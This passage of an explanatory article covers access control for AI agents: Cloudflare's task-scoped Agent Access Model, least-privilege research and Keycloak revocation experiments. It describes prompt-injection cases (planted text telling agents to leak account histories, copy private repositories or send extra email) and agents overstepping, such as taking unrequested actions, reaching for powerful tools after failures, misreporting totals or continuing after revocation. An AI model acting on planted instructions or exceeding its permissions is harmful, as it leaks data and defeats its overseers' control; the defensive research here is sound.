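Regularly replacing refresh tokens and other long-lived secrets is more useful. Cloudflare now replaces its integration secrets every week. The attacker who stole Cloudflare's data first logged in about four and a half days before exporting it, so a weekly replacement on a random day would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling in between. But an attacker who knew the schedule could have exported the data sooner, and one who was still inside Drift's systems could have stolen the new secret too.

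Salesforce alerted Klue within about a day of the first suspicious activity, whereas the Drift thieves had at least ten days of access. Microsoft (2026) notes that thefts through integrations often looked like the integration's normal work and did not set off the usual sign-in alarms. Datadog still found clues in the Klue theft. The thieves caused bursts of failed requests by asking for tables that were too large or that the integration had no permission to read.

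An alert to a human would probably have come too late to interrupt a three-minute export, though at Cloudflare it could have come during the attacker's days of preparation. To stop a faster attacker, the platform would have to block suspicious queries automatically, which would sometimes cut off a legitimate integration during unusually heavy use.

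## Cloudflare's Agent Access Model: permissions for a single task

Drift's credential gave access to far more of Cloudflare's Salesforce account than a chat window required, and it worked even when nobody was chatting. In August 2026, a year after the theft, Cloudflare published a design for AI agents that avoids such standing credentials. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* proposes giving an agent only the permissions for one task and letting them expire when the task ends.

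Silverlock uses "agent" for a single run of a single task, whereas an agent in Microsoft's Entra register has a sponsor and an identity that may exist for years. Under Silverlock's definition, the same software doing the same job the next night is a new agent with new permissions. All the work in a run shares one upper limit on permissions and one level of trust. "Trust" here means what the run may still do, not how reliable anyone thinks the model is.

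### One night's reconciliation

Silverlock's example is a finance agent that runs every night. It collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a short summary to the finance team's channel. An existing template lists what this kind of task may do.

When the scheduler starts the task, a component called the Access Engine sets the ceiling before any of the agent's code runs:

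`ceiling = template ∩ initiator's authority ∩ agent service's authority`

It then applies any further limits from the company and the owners of the data. If the template allows three ledgers but the person or system that started the task may read only two, the run gets two. The agent can ask for less than the ceiling but never for more. In the example, the ceiling lasts ten minutes and contains five permissions:

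- fetch the processor's report
- read the first ledger
- read the second ledger
- open a support case with the processor
- post a summary to the finance channel.

Next, an Identity Broker exchanges the agent service's broad identity for a token that names the agent, the task and the party it acts for. The token expires by the time the task ends and is tied to a cryptographic key through DPoP, the method Okta recommended after the Drift theft. The harness that runs the agent holds this key and never gives it to the model, so an attacker who tricks the model into revealing everything it has seen does not get the key.

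For each call, the harness assembles the complete request, including the recipient, and freezes it. The Access Engine checks this request, and the harness sends it unchanged. Without the freeze, somebody could change the recipient after the check, because a DPoP proof covers a call's address and method but not its contents. Separate network controls block connections to destinations the task does not need, which limits the damage from a bug in the harness.

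The most unusual component is the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions during the run and never restores them. When the settlement report arrives, the company's policy classifies it as protected. The harness withholds the report from the model while the ratchet removes access to the processor and its support desk. The model gets the report only after every enforcement point has stopped using the old permissions, cleared its stored decisions and confirmed the change.

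One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction for the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the harness blocks the attempt because the agent no longer has that permission. The network controls would also block a direct connection. The agent can still post its summary to one channel, but only in a fixed format that has a status and totals and no free-text field.

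Access ends with the task, or after ten minutes if the task takes longer. Renewing the token cannot extend the limit or restore a permission that the ratchet removed. Access expires without anyone having to revoke it, which would have helped Klue if its abandoned credential was indeed how the attackers got in.

The ratchet's confirmations would also be useful evidence because they would show that each enforcement point had applied a change before the model received the data, whereas Entra's record of a disabled agent shows that an administrator ordered the change. But Silverlock requires these confirmations only for the ratchet. At the end of a task, the design relies on expiry, and it has no separate procedure for an administrator who wants to stop a run after three minutes.

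### Helpers under the same ceiling

If the finance agent starts helper agents, the run's ceiling and the ratchet apply to them too, so they cannot gain authority that the task never had. But the ceiling does not determine how much of the task's authority each helper should receive. For example, a helper that only formats the summary does not need to read the ledgers.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a harness for coding agents that divides the authority further. To request a helper, an agent must specify the helper's role, subtask and permissions. Each helper's permissions are derived from the limit for the whole task and kept in a separate store.

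Dividing permissions can create a different problem. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and asks two helpers to do it, giving each permission to buy one. Both helpers obey their limits, and the company ends up with two items. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the purchase for one helper before either buys, in a single step the other cannot interrupt.

### What a misled or compromised agent could reach

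A company could instead run a permanent finance agent with every permission its finance work might ever require. The permissions in the left column are invented, but they would not be unusual for an agent that also pays refunds and answers the finance team's questions.

| | Permanent finance agent | Run limited to the reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Ledgers | Read and edit all of them | Read two |
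| Payment processor | Reports, refunds and support cases | One report, and support cases until the report arrives |
| Messages | Any channel or email address | A fixed-format summary to one channel |
| Duration | Until somebody revokes it | Ten minutes at most |
| If planted text misleads the model | It could send out account histories, edit ledgers or pay refunds | It could post wrong totals |
| If a thief copies the token | The thief could use it from another computer | The token would not work without the harness's key |
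| If an attacker controls the harness | The attacker could do all of the above | The attacker could use the remaining permissions until they expire |

The last row probably overstates how much the limited run protects the company. An attacker who stays in the harness could wait for tomorrow's run, or for other tasks that use the same harness. The agent service also has the broad identity that the Identity Broker exchanges for tokens. Anyone who steals that identity, or takes over the broker, might be able to obtain tokens for new tasks. As with Entra's blueprints, the company has fewer things to protect, but an attacker can do more with each of them.

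### Why checking every request is not enough

The design applies zero trust by checking every call, even if it approved the same call a second earlier, and by refusing a token without its key. It applies least privilege through the template, the ceiling, the ten-minute limit and the ratchet. A company that adopts only the zero-trust checks may gain very little.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a common type of token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. If someone plants text instructing it to copy a private repository, GitHub can check every request and still approve it, because the token permits them all.

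Sometimes a scope cannot express the limit a task needs. With OAuth, a bank can ask a customer to let an agent make transfers, but an ordinary scope cannot limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each service work out from the user's task which call to expect. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account. Citi returns a signed balance of $400, so Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi and refuses a payment of $101 or a payment to anyone else. In the paper's tests, this method accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 harmful calls. It depends on the request being unambiguous and on each service's AI model translating it correctly.

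Cloudflare's design fixes the recipient in the template, and the harness checks the contents of each call. This avoids a mistake that Zhou and Zhang describe, in which a policy permits sending one summary to Alice but the system issues a token that permits sending mail to anyone. The mail server then correctly validates the token and delivers mail to Bob.

Even permissions for a single task are broader than any one step requires. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by counting the unneeded permissions an agent holds at each step and adding them up. The reconciliation has five permissions and four steps: fetch the report, read both ledgers one at a time, and post the summary. Without the ratchet, the agent would hold four unneeded permissions at every step, for a total of 16. The ratchet leaves three permissions after the first step, so two are unneeded at each of the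 remaining three steps and the total falls to 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10. Granting each permission just before its step and removing it right after would bring the total to zero.

Across twelve workflows that Yu and colleagues constructed, the average was 117.33 with full access, 26 with permissions fixed for the task, and zero with permissions for each step. In a small test, they also planted text instructing an agent to send a second email. The agent sent it in all nine runs where permissions lasted beyond their step, and in none of the three where they did not. But the researchers told the system in advance what each step required, which a company would have to find out for itself. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system between per-task and per-step permissions that withdraws them when a subtask ends.

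### When the task's needs are unknown

Permissions for a nightly reconciliation are easy to set because it needs the same access every night. A support agent looking into an unusual complaint may find halfway through that it needs access to the delivery records. Under Cloudflare's design, nobody can add that access to the current run, so somebody has to authorise a new task.

Silverlock's longer-term answer is to improve the templates. Software reviews the logs and proposes removing permissions that successful runs never use and adding ones whose absence made work fail. A person decides whether to accept each change, and changes apply only to future runs. Repeated refusals are not enough to justify a new permission, since an attacker could keep requesting something forbidden until it looked routine. This seems sensible for recurring tasks, but it does little for one-off tasks.

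For those, software would have to predict the permissions. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) built *MiniScope*, a system that calculates them. It reads each service's public documentation to learn which calls each OAuth scope permits. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope looks for the set of scopes that covers every call in the plan while permitting the fewest calls overall. Suppose a plan needs two calendar calls. One broad scope covers both but permits 15 calls, while two narrow scopes permit three and five. MiniScope picks the narrow scopes because together they permit only eight.

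It then asks the user to approve any scopes the agent does not already have. MiniScope also keeps the user's real credentials. The agent gets a session token that works only with MiniScope, which checks each call and attaches the real credential before forwarding it. In tests on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. When Zhu and colleagues asked leading commercial AI models to choose the scopes instead, the models found the best answer only 70–83% of the time.

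The researchers also used MiniScope to examine released connectors and found six with excessive permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that permitted 50 kinds of call, but its advertised features needed only 32. ChatGPT's Notion connector requested scopes that permitted 32 and needed 13.

MiniScope has to take the agent's plan as given, so it calculates the smallest set of permissions for that plan even if the plan discloses more data than the task requires. There may also be more than one smallest set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their answer is unique. If it isn't, somebody has to choose which data the agent should reach.

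In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tried to predict the permissions each task needed from its description alone, using requests at an invented company. Limiting agents to what their department might need removed 27.9% of the risk, with each permission weighted by how dangerous it was. Adding a small AI model that read each task description raised this to 84.4%. However, 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and the 84.4% counts those wrongly removed permissions as reduced risk. Noyan had decided beforehand that a rate of wrongful removal above 10% would be too high for practical use. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate fell to 11%, but 42% of tasks received a permission they did not need, compared with 23% for the small model at similar settings.

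Coding agents also have trouble choosing the right permissions for a task. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng et al., 2026) tested how well models set file permissions for 120 tasks. The models often left out necessary permissions and granted unnecessary ones in the same answer, and more reasoning did not fix this. A person writing a template can make both mistakes too, but can correct the template before the next run.

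Parkinson and colleagues propose letting an agent's authority grow during a task. The agent starts with very little and can temporarily borrow more, within limits its owner has set, from a budget that refills over time. Borrowing uses more of the budget as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out. The amount used is multiplied by `1 / (1 − share of the combination already held)`, which gives 1.5 for one of the three, 3 for two, and a refusal for the third. This is more flexible than Cloudflare's ratchet, but the researchers have not yet shown how well it works in practice.

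### When narrow permissions interrupt work

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues for measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks, because a design that refused every request would block every attack.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) measured part of this downside by running twelve coding agents on 89 tasks with and without typical company restrictions. Under the strictest rules, the agents could reach only listed network addresses, could write to only a few folders and had no administrator privileges. Every agent did worse and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5's fell by only 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167.3%. The rules made seven of the tasks impossible.

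These restrictions were general and not tailored to the task, so a good template might hinder the agents less. The agents also learned of the rules only when something failed. An agent that could read its own permission ceiling might waste less effort, but it still could not complete the seven impossible tasks.

Asking a person whenever the agent needs more access does not solve the problem either. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of permission requests. Silverlock compares such requests to the old Windows prompts that people learned to click away. He would ask people to approve only templates and a few high-risk actions. The agent could take any other action within the ceiling without a prompt, and actions outside it would fail.

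MiniScope requires confirmation more often. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Automatic approval reduces these interruptions but also makes mistakes. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), an automatic approval system built by Anthropic missed about nine (17%) of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped.

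### When a permitted action does harm

The reconciliation agent could still tell the finance team that the ledgers match when they don't. It is allowed to post a summary, and the summary's format can't show whether the totals are right. If a theft caused the difference, the team might not investigate. Silverlock concedes that the design does not prove that every permitted output is safe, and that data could still leak through a compromised destination or a summary format that allows too much.

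A permitted action can also become wrong while the agent works. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out that a call can still satisfy every rule after the evidence behind it is out of date. For example, a refund might be within the agent's permissions even though the customer has just withdrawn the complaint.

Agents can also do harm without an attacker. Rashidi's survey cites a study in which agents took harmless-looking actions that nobody had requested in up to 17.1% of cases. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a choice between modest and powerful tools in 544 invented scenarios where either would do the job. Six models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Models used powerful tools more often after failures. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in five scenarios, and in another 35 after two modest tools had returned errors. Newer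 models may choose better, but leaving the powerful tool out of the template is safer because it works whichever tool the model would choose.

Silverlock leaves open the problem of sharing one agent among people with different permissions. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, and both use the same agent in a shared channel. If the agent answers Bob using figures it read for Alice, it leaks them without breaking into anything. Cloudflare's design requires each run to have one fixed set of permissions, so a company would have to run the agent separately for each person or limit it to what both may see. Silverlock does not think anyone can yet build a complete solution.

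### What Cloudflare runs and what it proposes

Cloudflare sells access controls, and its *Building the agentic cloud* (2026) promotes several for agents, including its Access product and a portal for MCP servers. Silverlock recommends putting credentials, tool checks and network controls on a programmable network platform, the kind of product Cloudflare sells. Much of the research above supports the argument for smaller permissions, which does not depend on buying such a platform. But Silverlock gives no measurements of the complete design, and acknowledges that no existing standard provides two of its requirements, the ratchet and the shared log format.

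Cloudflare has deployed a simpler system internally. *WriteGuard*, by Roe-Meschke and Johnson, describes a layer of controls for the company's 27 internal MCP servers. The layer sorts tools into four levels of risk, from reading to critical actions, and administrators can disable any tool. An agent can read a proposed code change and comment on it, but WriteGuard blocks the agent from merging the change, because merging usually starts a deployment.

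WriteGuard gives an agent the permissions of the employee it works for, minus the disabled tools, and does not limit them to a task. The six cyber security agencies favour giving agents their own accounts, but Roe-Meschke and Johnson decided against this because separate accounts would have meant a second set of permissions to manage. WriteGuard instead adds the agent's session to the employee's name in the log and, where the application allows, to the text the agent writes.

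Cloudflare begins with an imagined engineer, Joe, whose agent closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon because its instructions were too broad. WriteGuard would make the responsible session much easier to find. It would probably not have stopped the agent, since Cloudflare normally permits actions at the risk level of a ticket update. A template that named the tickets to clean up could have stopped it.

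WriteGuard is still in private beta. Cloudflare has released narrower permissions for some of its own services, and customers can now limit an agent to individual Workers (programs that run on Cloudflare's network). A company could use these controls to build part of the Agent Access Model today, but it would have to write the task templates and build the ratchet itself.

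## The Keycloak experiments: when a revocation is complete

Cloudflare's design lets an agent's access expire with its task, but an administrator sometimes has to end it sooner. The revocation then has to reach every gateway that might still accept the agent's credentials. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when it reaches only some of them, using eight gateways and Keycloak, an open-source identity provider. Four gateways kept allowing calls under the revoked authority, although the system responsible for updating them had confirmed receiving the revocation.

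### How a revocation travels

Under the OAuth revocation standard (Lodderstedt et al.), a program sends a token to the server that issued it and asks the server to cancel it. A program can cancel only its own tokens, so the support agent's software can cancel the agent's token but a separate security tool cannot. Some servers cannot cancel access tokens, so those tokens keep working until they expire.

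Parecki's proposal, Global Token Revocation, would let an outside party, such as an identity provider or a security tool, ask a server to revoke all of a user's tokens. The server must revoke the refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before it issues new ones. It should also revoke the access tokens, but it may report success without doing so. Because the request names a user, an administrator who used it to stop one agent working on an employee's behalf would probably sign the employee out of that service too. The draft expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force.

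Other services also need to be notified when the identity provider ends a session. Darimont (2026), in *Experimental Shared Signals Framework support in Keycloak*, explains that an application usually keeps a user signed in until it next refreshes its token, which may happen minutes or hours later, or never. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security messages from one system to another without waiting for that refresh. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the messages about changes to sessions and credentials. The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body, approved both in September 2025.

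*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a CAEP message called "session revoked", which can include the time at which the sender ended the session. A gateway may start refusing calls much later.

The sender can push such a message to the receiver, or the receiver can poll, which means fetching waiting messages at intervals. *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, by Backman, Jones and colleagues, specifies the polling method. With push delivery, the receiver checks the message, stores it and should immediately return the success code 202, before processing it further. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, by Backman, Jones and colleagues, notes that the messages "are not commands", so receivers may ignore those that aren't relevant to them. Once a receiver has returned the 202, it can't rely on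 the sender to send the message again.

| Success response | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| 200 from OAuth token revocation | The issuer has cancelled the token, or the token was already invalid | A server that checks only the signature and expiry time may accept the token |
| 204 from Global Token Revocation | The server has begun revoking the user's tokens | Access tokens may work until they expire |
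| 202 from a Shared Signals receiver | The receiver has checked and stored the message | The receiver may never act on the message |

Global Token Revocation also has an optional completion notice, which a server can send after revoking all the user's tokens and enforcing the new sign-in. The notice is better evidence than the 204, but the server can send it without confirmation from gateways that keep their own copies of permissions.

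*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026) lists what senders and receivers must support to work together, but it does not require a receiver to report that it has ended a session. The profile is still a draft. The working group agreed in September to make changes and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

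The identity provider can also fail to send notice of a revocation. According to Keycloak's documentation, *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)*, Keycloak by default sends messages only about users whom somebody has explicitly subscribed. If an administrator overlooks this setting, Keycloak can end a session without notifying anyone. Keycloak makes up to eight attempts by default to push a message, then sets it aside for 30 days so that an administrator can inspect it. Keycloak's test message checks only the connection to the receiver. The feature is experimental, and the documentation advises against using it in production.

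### Six stages and a formula

Liu and colleagues consider a system in which the identity provider sends revocations to receivers, and each receiver passes them on to several gateways. The gateways store copies of the agent's permissions, so they can allow or deny a call without contacting the identity provider. The researchers divide a revocation into six stages:

- C0, recorded: the identity provider records the revocation.
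- C1, queued: the identity provider saves a signed message to send.
- C2, acknowledged: the receiver returns a success code or, if it polls, confirms that it has the message.
- C3, stored: the receiver has checked the message and saved it permanently.
- C4, enforced: every gateway has saved an instruction to deny the agent and has issued a receipt.
- C5, no effect: no forbidden change gets through any of the gateways during a stated period.

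A receipt identifies the gateway, the authority that has ended, the revocation message, the channel it arrived through and the time the gateway applied it. Cloudflare's ratchet requires similar confirmations before the model receives protected data.

The revocation is complete when this holds:

`Complete(e, W) = C0(e) ∧ [C4(g, e) ∧ C5(g, e, W) for every gateway g in G(e)]`

Here `e` is the delegated authority, such as support-agent-17's permission to edit customer records, and `G(e)` is the set of gateways that might accept it. `W` is the period when somebody watches for effects, and `∧` means "and". With eight gateways, the formula has 17 conditions: one record at the identity provider, eight receipts, and eight checks, one per gateway, that no forbidden change passed through. If any condition fails, the revocation is incomplete.

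The formula omits C1, C2 and C3 because they only track the message's progress. They can't replace the last two stages. Suppose an administrator revokes the support agent's access on Monday, and every gateway applies the revocation. On Tuesday the administrator revokes another agent's access, but the link to one gateway fails. That gateway keeps the old permission, and the second agent changes a customer's address.

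On both days the identity provider recorded the revocation and queued the message, and the receiver acknowledged and stored it. A rule that uses only this evidence must give the same answer on both days, so it will be wrong on one of them, because the revocation was complete on Monday but not on Tuesday. More detailed records of the first four stages would not help because, as Zhao argued about logs, no check can distinguish two histories that leave the same record.

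The administrator therefore needs evidence from the gateways and from the systems the agent could change. Without it, the administrator has to make a strong assumption about the gateways, for example that each one denies all calls soon after losing contact.

### One receiver cut off from its gateways

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues rented 16 servers from Amazon. Eight ran the gateways. The other eight ran Keycloak, its database, two receivers, a file service, a second database for the agent's changes, the program that sent the calls, and a controller that caused the fault.

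The 225 calls came from recordings of an agent working on MCPMark, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools through MCP. The recordings did not include the details of the original changes, so the researchers substituted a simple change for each call. In 112 calls the change created a file, and in 113 it added a row to the database. Receiver A was responsible for four gateways, which together handled 113 calls, and receiver B for the other four, which handled 112.

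The researchers caused the fault by blocking only the traffic that receiver B used to update its gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and calls could still reach all eight gateways, the file service and the database. They left these connections working because a general outage would also have stopped the calls, making the gateways seem to be enforcing the revocation.

Each of the 30 blocks paired a normal revocation with one in which receiver B was cut off. The researchers alternated the order, and after each cut they restored the link and tested again. In every phase they opened a session in Keycloak, ended it, waited for the gateways to reach the expected state and sent all 225 calls. They then repeated the 30 blocks on a second set of 16 servers. Every block on both sets gave the same result:

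| Phase | Receiver B's evidence | Calls allowed | Changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Acknowledged and stored; four gateway receipts | 0 of 225 | 0 |
| Receiver B cut off | Acknowledged and stored; no gateway receipts | 112 of 225 | 56 files and 56 rows |
| Link restored | Stored; four gateway receipts | 0 of 225 | 0 |

The researchers counted the changes in the file service and the database, so the result does not depend on the gateways' own reports. Over 30 blocks, the cut-off gateways allowed 3,360 calls on each set of servers, and every call made its change. In the recovery phase, the four gateways denied everything once the revocation reached them, so they were not simply broken.

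The layout fixed the figure of 49.78% in advance, because receiver B's gateways handled 112 of the 225 calls. If receiver B had been responsible for only two gateways, the figure would have been about 25%. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often receivers lose contact with gateways in real companies, and running 60 blocks instead of one doesn't change that. The repetition shows only that the result is stable and that the fault stayed on receiver B's side every time.

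One possible objection is that the researchers wrote the receivers, the gateways and the software that translates Keycloak's messages, and chose which link to break. They partly answered this by replacing their own denial code with Open Policy Agent, a policy engine that others maintain. In that test, run on a single machine, they cut off the engine that controlled the file calls, and 112 of 225 calls again took effect. They still wrote the connecting software themselves, but the central finding depends little on who wrote the software, because the push standard tells receivers to acknowledge a message before acting on it. Liu and colleagues don't blame Keycloak, which had correctly recorded that the receiver acknowledged the message.

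Adding a second way to deliver messages might not have repaired the fault. In a smaller test, one receiver polled Keycloak instead of waiting for a push, and its gateway denied all 225 calls. But polling could not recover a pushed message that a receiver had already acknowledged, because Keycloak no longer held it for delivery. Liu and colleagues suggest starting the repair when a gateway's receipt is missing, or keeping the message pending until the receipts arrive.

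### A live agent after revocation

The main experiment replayed a fixed list of calls, but a real agent might give up after a refusal or try another way. So Liu and colleagues also ran MCPMark's unmodified agent with GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model. It attempted ten file and database tasks twice under each of three conditions, for 60 runs. In one condition, the agent kept its access throughout. In the other two, the researchers ended its Keycloak session just after its first tool call, before it received the result.

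When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 later calls in 17 of the 20 runs. The gateways denied all 31, and nothing changed. In the remaining three runs, the agent stopped after its first call.

When the receivers had the revocation but the gateway on the agent's route did not, the agent made 344 later calls across 18 of 20 runs, and all of them got through. They caused 145 effects across 16 runs, 66 in files and 79 in the database.

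The 31 and 344 calls are not directly comparable, because the agent made about two further calls per run when it was refused and about 19 when its access worked. The difference is still useful to an administrator, because it suggests that a missed gateway can let an agent carry on with its whole task.

The other 199 allowed calls changed nothing, but some may have read data. The formula's last condition covers only changes, so on its own it would not count a revoked agent reading customer records as a violation. The researchers' monitoring program is stricter and treats any allowed call as a violation. It reported violations in all 18 runs with later calls, including two in which the agent changed nothing.

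The program also did not report the revocation as complete in the three runs where the agent made no later calls. This seems right, because without later calls, the runs couldn't show whether the gateway would block them. Cloudflare's logs after the Drift theft were weak evidence for the same reason, since the thief had left before anyone revoked the tokens.

The test is small, with one model and ten tasks, and the agent passed MCPMark's checks in only four of the 60 runs. It is evidence of what an agent attempts after revocation, but much weaker evidence of how much useful or harmful work the agent would finish. A current model would probably complete more of its tasks under the same fault.

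### When a monitor may report completion

The monitoring program applies the formula to a list, fixed beforehand, of the gateways, the calls to check and the observation period. It collects the gateways' receipts and decisions, along with separate observations from the systems the calls could change. It reports the revocation as complete only if every gateway has issued a receipt, every listed call has a recorded outcome, the period has ended, and no call got through. Otherwise it reports partial enforcement, insufficient evidence or a violation.

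A gateway can return a genuine receipt for a revocation it has already violated. For example, it might allow a file change at 9:06, after the revocation was issued, and apply the revocation only at 9:07. A monitor that checked only the gateways' final state would miss the violation.

Liu and colleagues used eight cases to compare this rule with two weaker ones. The revocation was complete in only one case.

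| Rule for reporting completion | Correctly reported complete | Wrongly reported complete | Correctly not reported complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver has stored the revocation (C3) | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Every gateway has issued a receipt (C4) | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| The full rule | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The receipts rule was wrong in five cases. In one, the observation period was still open. In another, there was no evidence about effects, and in the other three, the monitor had evidence of a violation. Receipts are much better than an acknowledgement, but they do not show what happened before the gateway applied the revocation or whether the denial worked.

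The full rule's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the cases to test their own monitor, wrote the expected answers according to their own definition of completion, and did the comparison afterwards. The audit illustrates well the mistakes each weaker rule allows, but the rates of seven and five in eight can't be generalized beyond these cases.

A "complete" verdict also covers only the listed gateways, calls and period. If the company forgets to list an old gateway to the customer database, the monitor can report completion while that gateway still accepts the agent's credentials. The verdict cannot rule out a call the day after the period ends. The monitor accepts the evidence for the first three stages without checking it, and anyone who could alter its stored receipts could alter its verdict.

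Running the monitor would add little overhead at the support desk's scale. Saving all the receipts took 3.8 seconds with 1,024 gateways, and saving the observed outcomes took 10.2 seconds with 10,000 calls. Keeping the list of gateways complete is likely to be harder, given how many companies in the Gather survey had found agents they did not know about.

A company can also measure how long a revocation takes. Lane (2026), in *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works*, describes an essay by Michał Piszczek, who uses "Revocation Completion Time" for the time between the decision to revoke and the moment the last listed route refuses the agent. Piszczek suggests that, for privileged changes, 99% of revocations should finish within five seconds in every region the company runs. The list of routes matters here too, because covering 99% of routes is a failure if the missing 1% leads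 to payments.

To measure how long revocation takes, Piszczek proposes that a company issue a credential, use it on every route, revoke it and keep sending calls until every route rejects them. The company would then repeat the test while delaying or dropping messages, restarting a service or setting a clock wrong. The slowest route matters more than the average because an attacker needs only one route that still accepts the credential.

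A faster agent can do more during the same delay. Piszczek calculates that an agent performing 100 actions a second could perform 90,000 during the life of a 15-minute token.

### Short expiry and denial by default

No message can reach a gateway that is permanently cut off, so only a rule already in place there can stop it from accepting a revoked agent's calls. Two such rules are common.

With short expiry, the gateway's copy of a permission expires after a fixed time, such as 60 seconds, unless the issuer renews it. When an administrator revokes the agent, the issuer stops renewing the permission. With denial by default, the gateway refuses calls once it loses contact with the issuer, either immediately or after a set period. Security engineers call this "failing closed". A gateway that keeps allowing calls after losing contact "fails open".

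Both rules also stop legitimate agents when the connection fails for an ordinary reason. Suppose four gateways lose contact for ten minutes, just after an administrator revokes one agent. Each gateway handles one legitimate call a second, and the revoked agent also makes one call a second through one of them. If renewals use the broken connection too, and the last ones arrived just before it failed, the results are:

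| Rule at the gateway | Revoked agent's calls allowed | Legitimate calls refused |
|---|---|---|
| Keep allowing calls | 600 | 0 |
| Permission expires after 60 seconds | 60 | 2,160 |
| Deny after 30 seconds of silence | 30 | 2,280 |
| Check every call and deny if there is no answer | 0 | 2,400 |

In this invented example, the company loses four legitimate calls for each second it cuts from the revoked agent's access. A company with frequent network faults and few revocations might reasonably accept a longer delay.

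If only the revocation message is lost, a gateway that denies calls after a period of silence still receives other messages, so it never starts denying calls. With short expiry, the revoked agent still loses access when its permission expires, because the issuer does not renew it, while legitimate agents continue to get renewals. Short expiry is therefore the better protection against a fault or an attacker that selectively blocks revocations.

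Liu and colleagues compared ten approaches in a simulation of 1,000 gateways, with a fifth of them cut off from revocation messages. Checking every call and denying on failure reduced availability by 20% and required 600 messages per gateway. A 60-second expiry failed their test because the gateway never received a revocation, so it could not produce evidence of having applied one. This makes expiry a poor source of receipts, but the old permission still ended after 60 seconds.

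Two approaches met all the researchers' criteria without reducing availability. In one, gateways checked a signed log of revocations every ten seconds, which let through an average of about 51 calls per gateway after revocation. The other pushed each revocation directly to the gateways and let them separately recover missed messages from one another or from a log. It let through fewer than one call per gateway but used eight messages instead of six. When the researchers cut off half the gateways, the second approach still let through fewer than two calls per gateway, but it used 9.5 messages, above the limit of 8.1 they had set beforehand. A company that can accept more messages might still prefer it. These were simplified models, so a company would have to test the real products.

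Lane points out that for gateways that check a log, the interval between checks is a security setting as well as a performance one, because it limits how long a revoked agent can keep its access.

Companies can also do the opposite and rely on revocation messages so that tokens can last longer. *CAEP Use Case* (Tulshibagwale, 2024) describes how Microsoft extended some tokens from one hour to 24 because a security event could end the session early. Longer-lived tokens need fewer renewals and lead to fewer interruptions when the issuer is unavailable. But if the revocation message is lost, as it was between receiver B and its gateways, the token can stay valid for up to a day. Tulshibagwale helped write CAEP and worked for a company that sold products based on it, so the article naturally emphasises the benefit.

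Without receipts, the six-stage argument requires a strong assumption, which short expiry can also supply. If every gateway checks the expiry time and has a correct clock, an administrator can infer that a 60-second permission no longer works after 60 seconds, even at a gateway that nobody can reach. The administrator should test this beforehand, because a gateway that ignores expiry or has a slow clock could accept an expired permission.

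The company can set different rules for different actions. For high-impact work, Liu and colleagues suggest either pausing new calls until the gateway receipts arrive or checking each new call with the issuer. At the support desk, a gateway that has lost contact could refuse refunds immediately but let agents look up opening hours for another ten minutes.

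## Delegated and unfinished work after revocation

In the Keycloak experiments, the researchers knew whose access should end and tested whether every gateway had stopped allowing it. When agents delegate to one another, an administrator also has to work out who should lose access. The support agent may have passed work to a ticket-writing agent, which may have passed some of it to a translation agent at another company. Any of these agents may also have started work that will finish without it, such as a queued message.

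*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing the agents. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a procedure for closing off the unfinished work.

### Which agents should lose access

A delegation graph records who has given authority to whom. Each agent is a point, and each delegation is an arrow from the giver to the receiver. The arrows begin at one or more roots, sources that everyone involved has agreed to trust, such as a company's administrators. An agent has authority as long as a path of valid delegations leads to it from a root. Each graph should cover a single permission, since an agent might get permission to read customer records from one source and to edit them from another.

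Suppose somebody withdraws one delegation, `e`, from a graph, `G`. Under the rule, an agent loses access if a path led to it before the withdrawal and none does afterwards:

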